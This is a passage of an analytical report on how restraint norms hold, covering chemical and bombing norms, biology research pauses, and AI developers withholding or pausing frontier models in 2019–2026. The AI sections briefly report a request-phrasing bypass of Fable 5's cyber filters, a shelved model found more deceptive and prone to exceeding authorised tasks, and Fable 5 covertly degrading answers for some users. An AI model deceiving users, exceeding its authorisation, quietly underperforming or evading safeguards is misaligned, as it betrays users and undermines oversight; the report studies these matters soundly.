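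The OPCW rewarded this cooperation in July, when its Executive Council decided by consensus to restore Syria's rights and privileges, according to a Syrian state news agency report (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). A penalty that ends when the behaviour changes gives a new government a reason to open its weapons stores to inspectors, though this penalty did not make Assad do so.

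Much of the recent pressure on the norm comes from less lethal or more ordinary chemicals. Chlorine has so many industrial uses that no treaty could ban owning it, so a chlorine attack is easier to deny. In Ukraine, the OPCW has found tear gas in samples from the front. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services accused Russian troops of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive soldiers from their trenches. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The norm against milder agents is therefore weakening in the largest European war since 1945, though the norm against nerve gas on the battlefield remains fairly strong.

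### Which breaches spread

| Breach | Did it spread to other users? | Could the other side respond in kind? | Whose forces wanted to fight this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German chlorine attack, 1915 | Yes, within months | Yes | Both sides, to break the stalemate in the trenches |
| Italian gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | No | Italy's |
| Sinking of the Athenia, 1939 | Yes, by spring 1940 | Yes | Germany's submariners |
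| Polish gas at Jasło, 1939 | No | Yes | Neither side's |
| British raids on Germany, May 1940 | Not at first | Yes | Britain's air force |
| German bombs on London, August 1940 | Yes, at once | Yes | Britain's air force |
| Iraqi gas, 1980s | Hardly | Barely | Iraq's |
| Syrian gas, from 2013 | To one armed group | Mostly not | The Syrian government's |

The threat of retaliation discourages the first use, but once someone has broken the norm, retaliation spreads the breach. Ethiopia, Iran and the Syrian opposition had little or nothing to retaliate with, which made them easier targets but also kept the breaches from escalating into an exchange of attacks.

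Retaliation can't explain the pattern of restraint in the Second World War, because Britain and Germany could both have responded in kind with all three weapons. Restraint varied with whether the armed forces thought the weapon useful, so Legro's explanation fits these cases best. Stigma matters more over decades. It helped to keep gas out of ordinary military planning, and it led later violators to lie about what they had done. Verification explains the least, since the ban on gas held in Europe without any inspectors, and no one needed inspectors to see the sunken ships and burning cities. Verification helps most in ambiguous incidents, where reliable facts make it harder to use the incident as a pretext.

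Several of these escalations began with real or claimed mistakes, such as a captain attacking a liner he said he had mistaken for a warship, or a dozen bombers flying off course. AI companies may be especially prone to such incidents because a rival's capabilities and safeguards are hard to judge from outside. A company organised around releasing models resembles the British air force of 1940 more than the armies that disliked gas, and it would probably treat a rival's questionable release as permission to make its own.

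## Have scientists held back risky research without being forced to?

Biologists have several times agreed to stop experiments that no law forbade. Their position was more like an AI company's than an army's, because the work promised benefits and whoever finished first would get the credit, and perhaps a patent. A researcher who kept to such an agreement could be beaten by a rival who ignored it.

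### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

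The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and continued to defer a few of the riskiest experiments. The general pause had lasted about seven months.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach. According to ORF Middle East, Asilomar also influenced the laboratory safety levels now used worldwide. The NIH guidelines remained in place for decades after the pause ended. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them, when they were nearly 50 years old.

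Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken the pause. Western laboratories seem to have kept to it, but Soviet scientists carried on with recombinant DNA experiments while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Western scientists didn't know about that programme, so their restraint doesn't show what they would have done if they had known that a rival was going ahead.

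### Bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. By 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Critics feared that there would be a laboratory accident or that someone would copy the work to make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

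The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers ended it for countries that had settled their safety rules, while those who depended on American money had to wait for a US decision. Few laboratories could do this work and most of the leading ones had signed, so anyone was unlikely to break the pause. Fouchier and Kawaoka also gave up less than it might seem, because they had already finished their main experiments, and both published them within six months. They delayed their follow-up work but kept the credit for being first.

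The US government imposed the next pause. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu and two other respiratory viruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such projects.

The Covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute, and in 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the order halted 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) goes further and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, with no end date. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters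 that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice.

American scientists first restrained this research by voluntary agreement, and restraint later became a condition of federal funding. The government can therefore punish those who defect, but only if they want its money. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight.

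### Heritable gene editing

Changes made to an embryo's genes may be passed on to later generations. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists and ethicists concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. The summit set no date and did not say who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

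He Jiankui, a researcher in China, broke the norm in 2018. He announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that a third edited baby had been born, as Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* recounts. Breaking the norm required only a widely available editing tool, a fertility clinic and willing couples, not a large laboratory. Several American scientists had known of the plan, and some advised He against it, but none warned about it publicly.

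Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and his university dismissed him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Iraq's government had faced almost no penalty for using gas, but He lost his career and his freedom. Nobody else is known to have produced a gene-edited baby since.

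Companies are now testing the norm. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. The first two have since closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. We can therefore learn little about the norm from their failure. A co-founder of Manhattan Genomics has already started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company wants to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. It is trying to win the argument before it acts, a mechanism Goddard and Larkin call contestation.

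Much of the opposition comes from the gene therapy field. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats a call by three organisations for a ten-year moratorium. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that develop treatments for existing patients. These companies would probably suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public or regulators against gene editing in general, so they also have a commercial reason for restraint. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) gives three reasons to wait at least ten years: there is little medical need, safety is unproven, and questions of ethics and governance are unresolved.

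### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror-image bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might not detect it, and antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria might not work against it, so it could spread widely through people, animals and crops.

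In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning against building mirror bacteria, which they thought would become possible within 10 to 30 years. Some of them had spent years working towards it. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research with this goal had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in declaring that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

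Public funders were paying for such research only a few years earlier. The science journalist Tom Ireland reports in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. China and the European Union had supported related projects. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned this work, and several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life.

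By February 2026 there was still no formal moratorium, although a UNESCO bioethics committee had recommended one. The American funding policy of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, but only in a footnote, and it applies only to federally funded research. No government had banned the research by law when Huxiu reported on the policy in September. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, confirms that mirror life still does not exist.

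Scientists agree much less about the steps that lead to a mirror bacterium. They can already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, which may become useful drugs. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in a cell that assembles proteins, would make those drugs easier to produce but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* quotes Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company working on mirror proteins and wants the limit set well short of the dangerous organism. He argues that if the limit were set just before it, even a slight breach would put the world at risk. But Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, considers it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research, according to MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

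Some scientists also doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin points out that mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria. Almost everyone accepts the norm, but nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the research that could make it possible continues for other reasons. Until someone can build one, the fact that nobody has broken the norm is weak evidence that it is strong.

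### Pauses and prohibitions

A pause has an agreed way to end, such as a date, a meeting or a set of safety rules, while an open-ended prohibition lasts until someone persuades everyone else to lift it.

| Restraint | Way out | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A conference on safety | Most work resumed after seven months, under rules that lasted decades |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days of discussion | Work resumed from January 2013 |
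| US funding moratorium, 2014 | A new system for reviewing projects | Ended after three years; a prohibition on funding followed in 2026 |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Proven safety and broad agreement, with no date | One known violator; the norm still stands |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Convincing evidence of safety, with no date | No known violator; nobody can build one yet |

The prohibitions' longer duration does not make them a stronger form of restraint than the pauses, because a pause that ends once its conditions are met has succeeded. Researchers can also agree to a pause more easily, since they know they will be able to resume their work. Biologists would hardly have accepted an open-ended ban on recombinant DNA, which almost every laboratory wanted to use.

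The norm against heritable genome editing lasted partly because few people gave up much by keeping it. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Editing also carries a risk of unintended genetic changes, so a cautious doctor would have waited even without the norm. Since 2018, the threat of prison has also helped maintain it.

A prohibition can also last because it stops researchers from gathering evidence that might end it. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives the example of geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but evidence is lacking because they have stopped even small experiments. Campaigners against mirror bacteria are trying to avoid this problem. The Centre for Long-Term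 Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which researchers can do without making a mirror organism.

A pause is the more realistic model for AI companies, and the staged releases they have tried resemble one. But the date or safeguard that ends a pause has to match the danger. The flu researchers based their original 60 days on how long they were willing to wait rather than how long it would take to make the experiments safe.

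### Reputation in a small field

Korzekwa's study for the research group AI Impacts summarises three cases in which people passed up or delayed a valuable technology: geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Fear of losing their reputation deterred people, as well as fines. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had defied medical ethics and infected volunteers with Covid-19, it would have lost its standing in the medical community and might not have survived.

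Scientists have the most influence while a technology is new, because policymakers and the public then tend to defer to what they see as the scientific consensus. The field is also small at that stage, so a few respected people can set its norms. Berg's letter had only 11 signatories, but they included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two inventors of the technique they wanted to restrict.

A few respected people can also end a norm. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo until, in Korzekwa's account, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold. He Jiankui had no comparable standing, and scientists treated him as an outcast. A norm may survive a violation by an outsider more easily than one by a leader of the field.

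Korzekwa doubts that AI researchers could make a topic taboo in the same way, because many have already built careers on it. The field is no longer small, though only a few companies build the most capable models. If one of the most respected of these companies released a dangerous model, it would probably damage the norm more than if an obscure company did.

### Was it easy because there was so little money in it?

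This objection is right about bird flu. The researchers risked losing grants, publications and time, but no company planned to sell a more contagious virus.

It is mostly right for mirror bacteria too. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) mentions hopes for more stable medicines and long-term data storage, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that by most accounts the bacteria lack substantial benefits. The commercial promise lies in individual mirror molecules, which the scientists deliberately left out of their warning. Experts at a roundtable summarised by the UK government (2025) wanted the same distinction, because a ban on everything called "mirror life" could end useful work on drugs and materials. AI companies can't separate the danger from the product so neatly, because the same model can find software flaws for a criminal or a paying customer.

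Recombinant DNA fits the objection less well, because it became the basis of an industry. In November 1974, in the middle of the pause, Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Some of the people who held back could therefore see that the technique was worth money. But they had put off only two kinds of experiment for a few months, and a patent application required neither. From the late 1970s, as the industry grew and the feared accidents did not happen, NIH relaxed its guidelines.

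Heritable editing is the best counterexample, because investors are already funding it. Preventive has raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*. The company says it is still doing preclinical research. However, US rules block the clinical use of edited embryos, so the norm isn't the only restraint. The sum is also tiny compared with annual AI funding, which Korzekwa put at around $100 billion in 2023.

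Korzekwa's own cases involve far more money. Geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet nobody has deployed it. But everyone would benefit from a cooler planet, whoever paid for it. Likewise, it is unclear whether Pfizer would have earned much more if its vaccine had been ready two months earlier. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier to capture. An AI company that withholds a model gives up revenue it would have earned, while the biologists who paused their experiments gave up hardly any.

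## How long have AI companies held back dangerous capabilities, and what ended the wait?

The most informative case of an AI company withholding a finished model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Earlier cases involved milder risks, such as fake news or a chatbot embarrassing its maker. Each wait could have ended because of better safeguards, a rival's release, the company's wish for revenue, or a government's decision.

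### GPT-2 and Google's chatbots

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that readers considered text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the August version. Waiting longer would have protected little in any case, because two recent computer science graduates had put their own copy of the full model online in August, after using about $50,000 worth of computing to make it.

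The lack of misuse and the existence of a copy were both reasons to release GPT-2, and we can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI published the weights, so the release would have broken both the capability norm and the safeguards norm if the model had been dangerous. By then, however, OpenAI no longer thought it was. The wait was much like the biologists' pauses, since OpenAI used it to gather evidence and then ended it.

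Google held back its chatbots from general release for just over three years. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but declined to offer a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. It presented a successor, LaMDA, in 2021 and let small groups of people try it in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff the company had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. On 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain.

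A rival clearly ended this wait. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, and Bloomberg reported in April that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it. Google seems to have lowered its standard for safeguards because it could not meet the old one in time. But hardly anyone thought that Bard could help people do severe harm, so the case is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. Google also had little to lose by waiting at first, because a chatbot might draw users away from the search engine that earned most of its money. Once ChatGPT threatened to take those users anyway, waiting put that revenue at risk.

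### Who could use Mythos, and when

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review that the company carried out beforehand to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

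Anthropic's written rules did not require it to withhold the model. The System Card states that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Anthropic therefore held back more than it had promised to, as we would expect of a company that follows a norm as well as its own rules. The drawback is that no rule specified when the wait should end.

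| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | –42 | Anthropic's staff gain Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 partners gain it for defensive work |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | The public gains Fable 5, with filters; existing partners gain Mythos 5, with fewer |
| 12 June | 66 | All customers lose both models after a government directive |
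| 22 June | 76 | OpenAI updates its own cybersecurity model to a similar level |
| 26 June | 80 | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | 85 | The public regains Fable 5, with an added filter |
| 6 October | 182 | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

The public got access 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after internal use began. The hacking ability itself reached outsiders in stages, and in October Anthropic was still vetting who could use it.

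### From "not yet" to "robust enough" in a week

Anthropic wrote on 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Fable 5 and said its new safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic could hardly have built the safeguards in seven days, and it did not claim to have. It had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. Most of this work must have been under way, and some of it finished, when Anthropic wrote that the safeguards did not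 exist.

The wording of the two announcements suggests an innocent explanation. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of ordinary programmers. On 9 June it accepted safeguards that were still strong but less precise, writing in its launch announcement that it had wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests and sent most of those about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

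Anthropic could thus have dropped the demand for precision without lowering its standard for safety. Outsiders had some evidence that the filters were strong. A public contest that paid people to break them produced no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities) in more than 1,000 hours. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out such methods, and that it only needed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch attackers in time.

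Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release Fable 5. The release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, so a successful launch could bring in a lot of money. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards.

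Competition probably mattered too, although no rival had released a comparable model to the public. On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If it believed this, it could have waited through the summer and still been first. The forecast would explain the effort to find flaws quickly, but not why Anthropic released the model that week.

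Safeguards probably determined the form of the release, while the desire for revenue and a lead over competitors influenced its date. Anthropic had stated its condition for release in April and then built something that plausibly met it, which a company looking only for an excuse would not have needed to do. But Anthropic itself judged whether the condition was met, and it had a strong financial interest in concluding that it was.

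The release broke the capability norm only if that norm covers the model itself rather than what people can do with it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes what most users received. The norm against giving everyone a powerful hacking tool held for as long as the filters worked.

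### The government directive

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

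The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The tested models included Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

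Anthropic's defence is that this way around the filters added almost no marginal risk if attackers could already get the same help from other models. That is a good argument about the reported flaws but a weaker one about the filters, because a method that gets past them for a harmless task may lead someone to a method that works for a harmful one. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, so that a small gap would expose only harmless ones. It also warned that recalling models over such narrow findings would halt new releases across the industry, since every developer's safeguards have similar gaps.

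Security may not have been the only motive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* notes that other reports blamed personality clashes.

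The government's treatment of OpenAI makes a purely technical explanation harder to accept. OpenAI updated its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 22 June and announced wider partnerships in countries such as France, Japan and South Korea. Axios found no sign of official objections. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, so the government was not worried only about models open to the public.

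The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to commit more staff and computing to joint work. According to Anthropic, government researchers agreed that even the old safeguards had been "extraordinarily strong". If so, the promises may have done as much as the filter to get the controls lifted.

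Anthropic waited because of a government order it disagreed with, so this was not voluntary restraint. The government in effect enforced a stricter version of the safeguards norm than the company had adopted, but it did not announce a standard that other developers could follow. In its statement objecting to the order, Anthropic also supported giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was transparent and fair.

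### When others caught up

On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. By this measure, OpenAI had caught up 76 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and less than three weeks after Anthropic predicted that rivals would need 6 to 12 months. One benchmark doesn't show that the models were equally good at attacking real systems, and Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, not its closest rival. But Anthropic's lead in this dangerous ability was probably much shorter than it expected.

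OpenAI's terms of access are as important as its speed, because it reached the capability without offering it to everyone. Axios reported in June that the company gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government bodies and corporate partners, much as Anthropic did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-required preview before their wider release in July, so from that point its restraint was no longer entirely voluntary.

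OpenAI's restrictions allowed Anthropic to keep its own. If OpenAI had sold an unfiltered hacking model to anyone who would pay, Anthropic's vetting would have annoyed its customers and protected almost nobody. We don't know whether Anthropic would have kept its restrictions in that case.

Open-weight developers are more likely to break the pattern. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were simple enough for small, older models to find, so this doesn't show that it matches Mythos. If open-weight models trail by less than a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, an equivalent of Mythos Preview should appear by spring 2027. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months gives a similar range. These are only estimates, but they suggest that Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders months rather than years.

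Partners used the time to find flaws, and by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 that they rated as serious or critical. But Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws was no longer the slow part, because people still had to check each one, report it and get a repair installed. An unrepaired flaw is still open to the next model that can find it, so the value of the wait depended on how quickly software makers repaired the flaws.

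### Was withholding Mythos just good marketing?

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity in 2019, and Anthropic faced the same suspicion over Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz". *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw the emphasis on safety as an attempt to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology. The two months of headlines probably helped Fable 5.

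Willison nevertheless thought the caution justified, and he checked one of Anthropic's examples. The company said Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found the fix in the public code, dated 25 March, and most of the lines around it were about 27 years old. He also cited the maintainers of Linux and curl, two widely used programs, who had been receiving large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws. These reports had once been mostly worthless, but many were now good.

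The maintainers' experience is evidence of the danger, but it also suggests that Mythos was not unique, since they were describing reports people had produced with various AI tools. Anthropic's own comparison is better evidence of a jump in capability. Its previous best model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the company repeated the experiment.

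Cost is a more serious rival explanation than publicity. Once partners' credits ran out, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens (units of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Even when it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough computing capacity. In April, Anthropic may have been unable to serve a model as expensive as Mythos Preview to everyone, in which case it would have given up little by holding it back.

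A shortage of computing would explain a high price or a waiting list, but not why Anthropic vetted its partners and restricted them to defensive cybersecurity work, when it could have sold the scarce capacity to the highest bidders for any purpose. Nor does it explain the filters on Fable 5, or the rule that Anthropic would store business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, which the company admitted was losing it goodwill. But the model became cheaper to run in the same two months that the safeguards improved, so we can't assume that better safeguards alone would have led to a release in June.

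Some of the restrictions also protected Anthropic's business. The filters blocked attempts to train competing models on Fable 5's answers, and Anthropic justified this by citing the risk that such copies would lack safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers to people trying to build advanced AI, without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic kept the restriction but began notifying users. Anthropic may have sincerely wanted to prevent misuse while also benefiting from a definition of misuse that included competition.

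Later models will be a better test of whether Anthropic was sincere about the filters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cybersecurity filters on one later model, Claude Opus 5, redirect requests less often than those on Fable 5, and that questions about biology and chemistry are no longer redirected. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less dangerous in those two fields, and it had also promised to reduce false alarms. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that was slowly relaxing its standards would make the same changes and could give the same reasons.

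### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

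OpenAI was worried more about what the model might do of its own accord than about what criminals might do with it. Filters against misuse would not have fixed a model that deceives its own users. The capability norm hardly applies here, since nobody proposed keeping a particular ability from the public. OpenAI did follow the safeguards norm, because it gave up a planned release after finding that the model failed its standard.

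The decision was probably less costly than withholding Mythos. An agent that lies and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so customers might have punished OpenAI for releasing it. The delay was also short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), so although the public never received GPT-6.1 Astra, it waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a model of the same family. OpenAI presumably thought it had corrected the problem, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement was real and how much came from training the model to do better on the same tests.

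### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and pausing the general release of new frontier models. News reports sometimes treated these two separate measures as one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused releases because safety and security had to keep up with the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) ties the end of the release pause to better filters against misuse.

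Anthropic delayed training to give staff time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

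In June, Anthropic argued that one company easing off while others continued would do little to reduce the risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*. Yet it adopted the November measures without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which is modest evidence that a company's restraint does not depend entirely on its rivals' restraint. Amodei still opposed a complete halt to AI development, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

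The company's finances had also changed. Its share sale had raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait when it announced the pause 11 days after its shares began trading. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the business. But the rise is a poor measure of their view of restraint, because rumours also spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

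The pause follows the safeguards norm, since Anthropic intends to release the models once its filters are good enough. It has the same weakness as the Mythos decision, because Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters meet that standard. In early December the pause was only days old, and Anthropic was still selling its existing models. The pause will cost Anthropic more if a rival releases something clearly better and customers start to leave.

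The earlier waits hardly affected internal deployment. Anthropic later said it would try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. That is much longer than the 24-hour review that preceded internal use of Mythos Preview, but much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had proposed as a rule for the whole industry.

### The cases compared

| Case | How long the public waited | What probably ended the wait | Capability norm | Safeguards norm |
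|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Almost nine months | Little sign of misuse; a copy was already online | Dropped once the model seemed harmless | Hardly applied to open weights |
| Google's chatbots, 2020–23 | About three years | ChatGPT | Not at issue | Apparently loosened |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 63 days, until Fable 5 | New filters, with revenue affecting the date | Kept for hacking, as far as the filters work | Kept, by the company's own judgement |
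| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | 19 days | A new filter and an agreement with the government | Not at issue | Enforced by the government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Never released | A successor replaced it | Not at issue | Kept |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Continuing | – | Not at issue | Kept so far |

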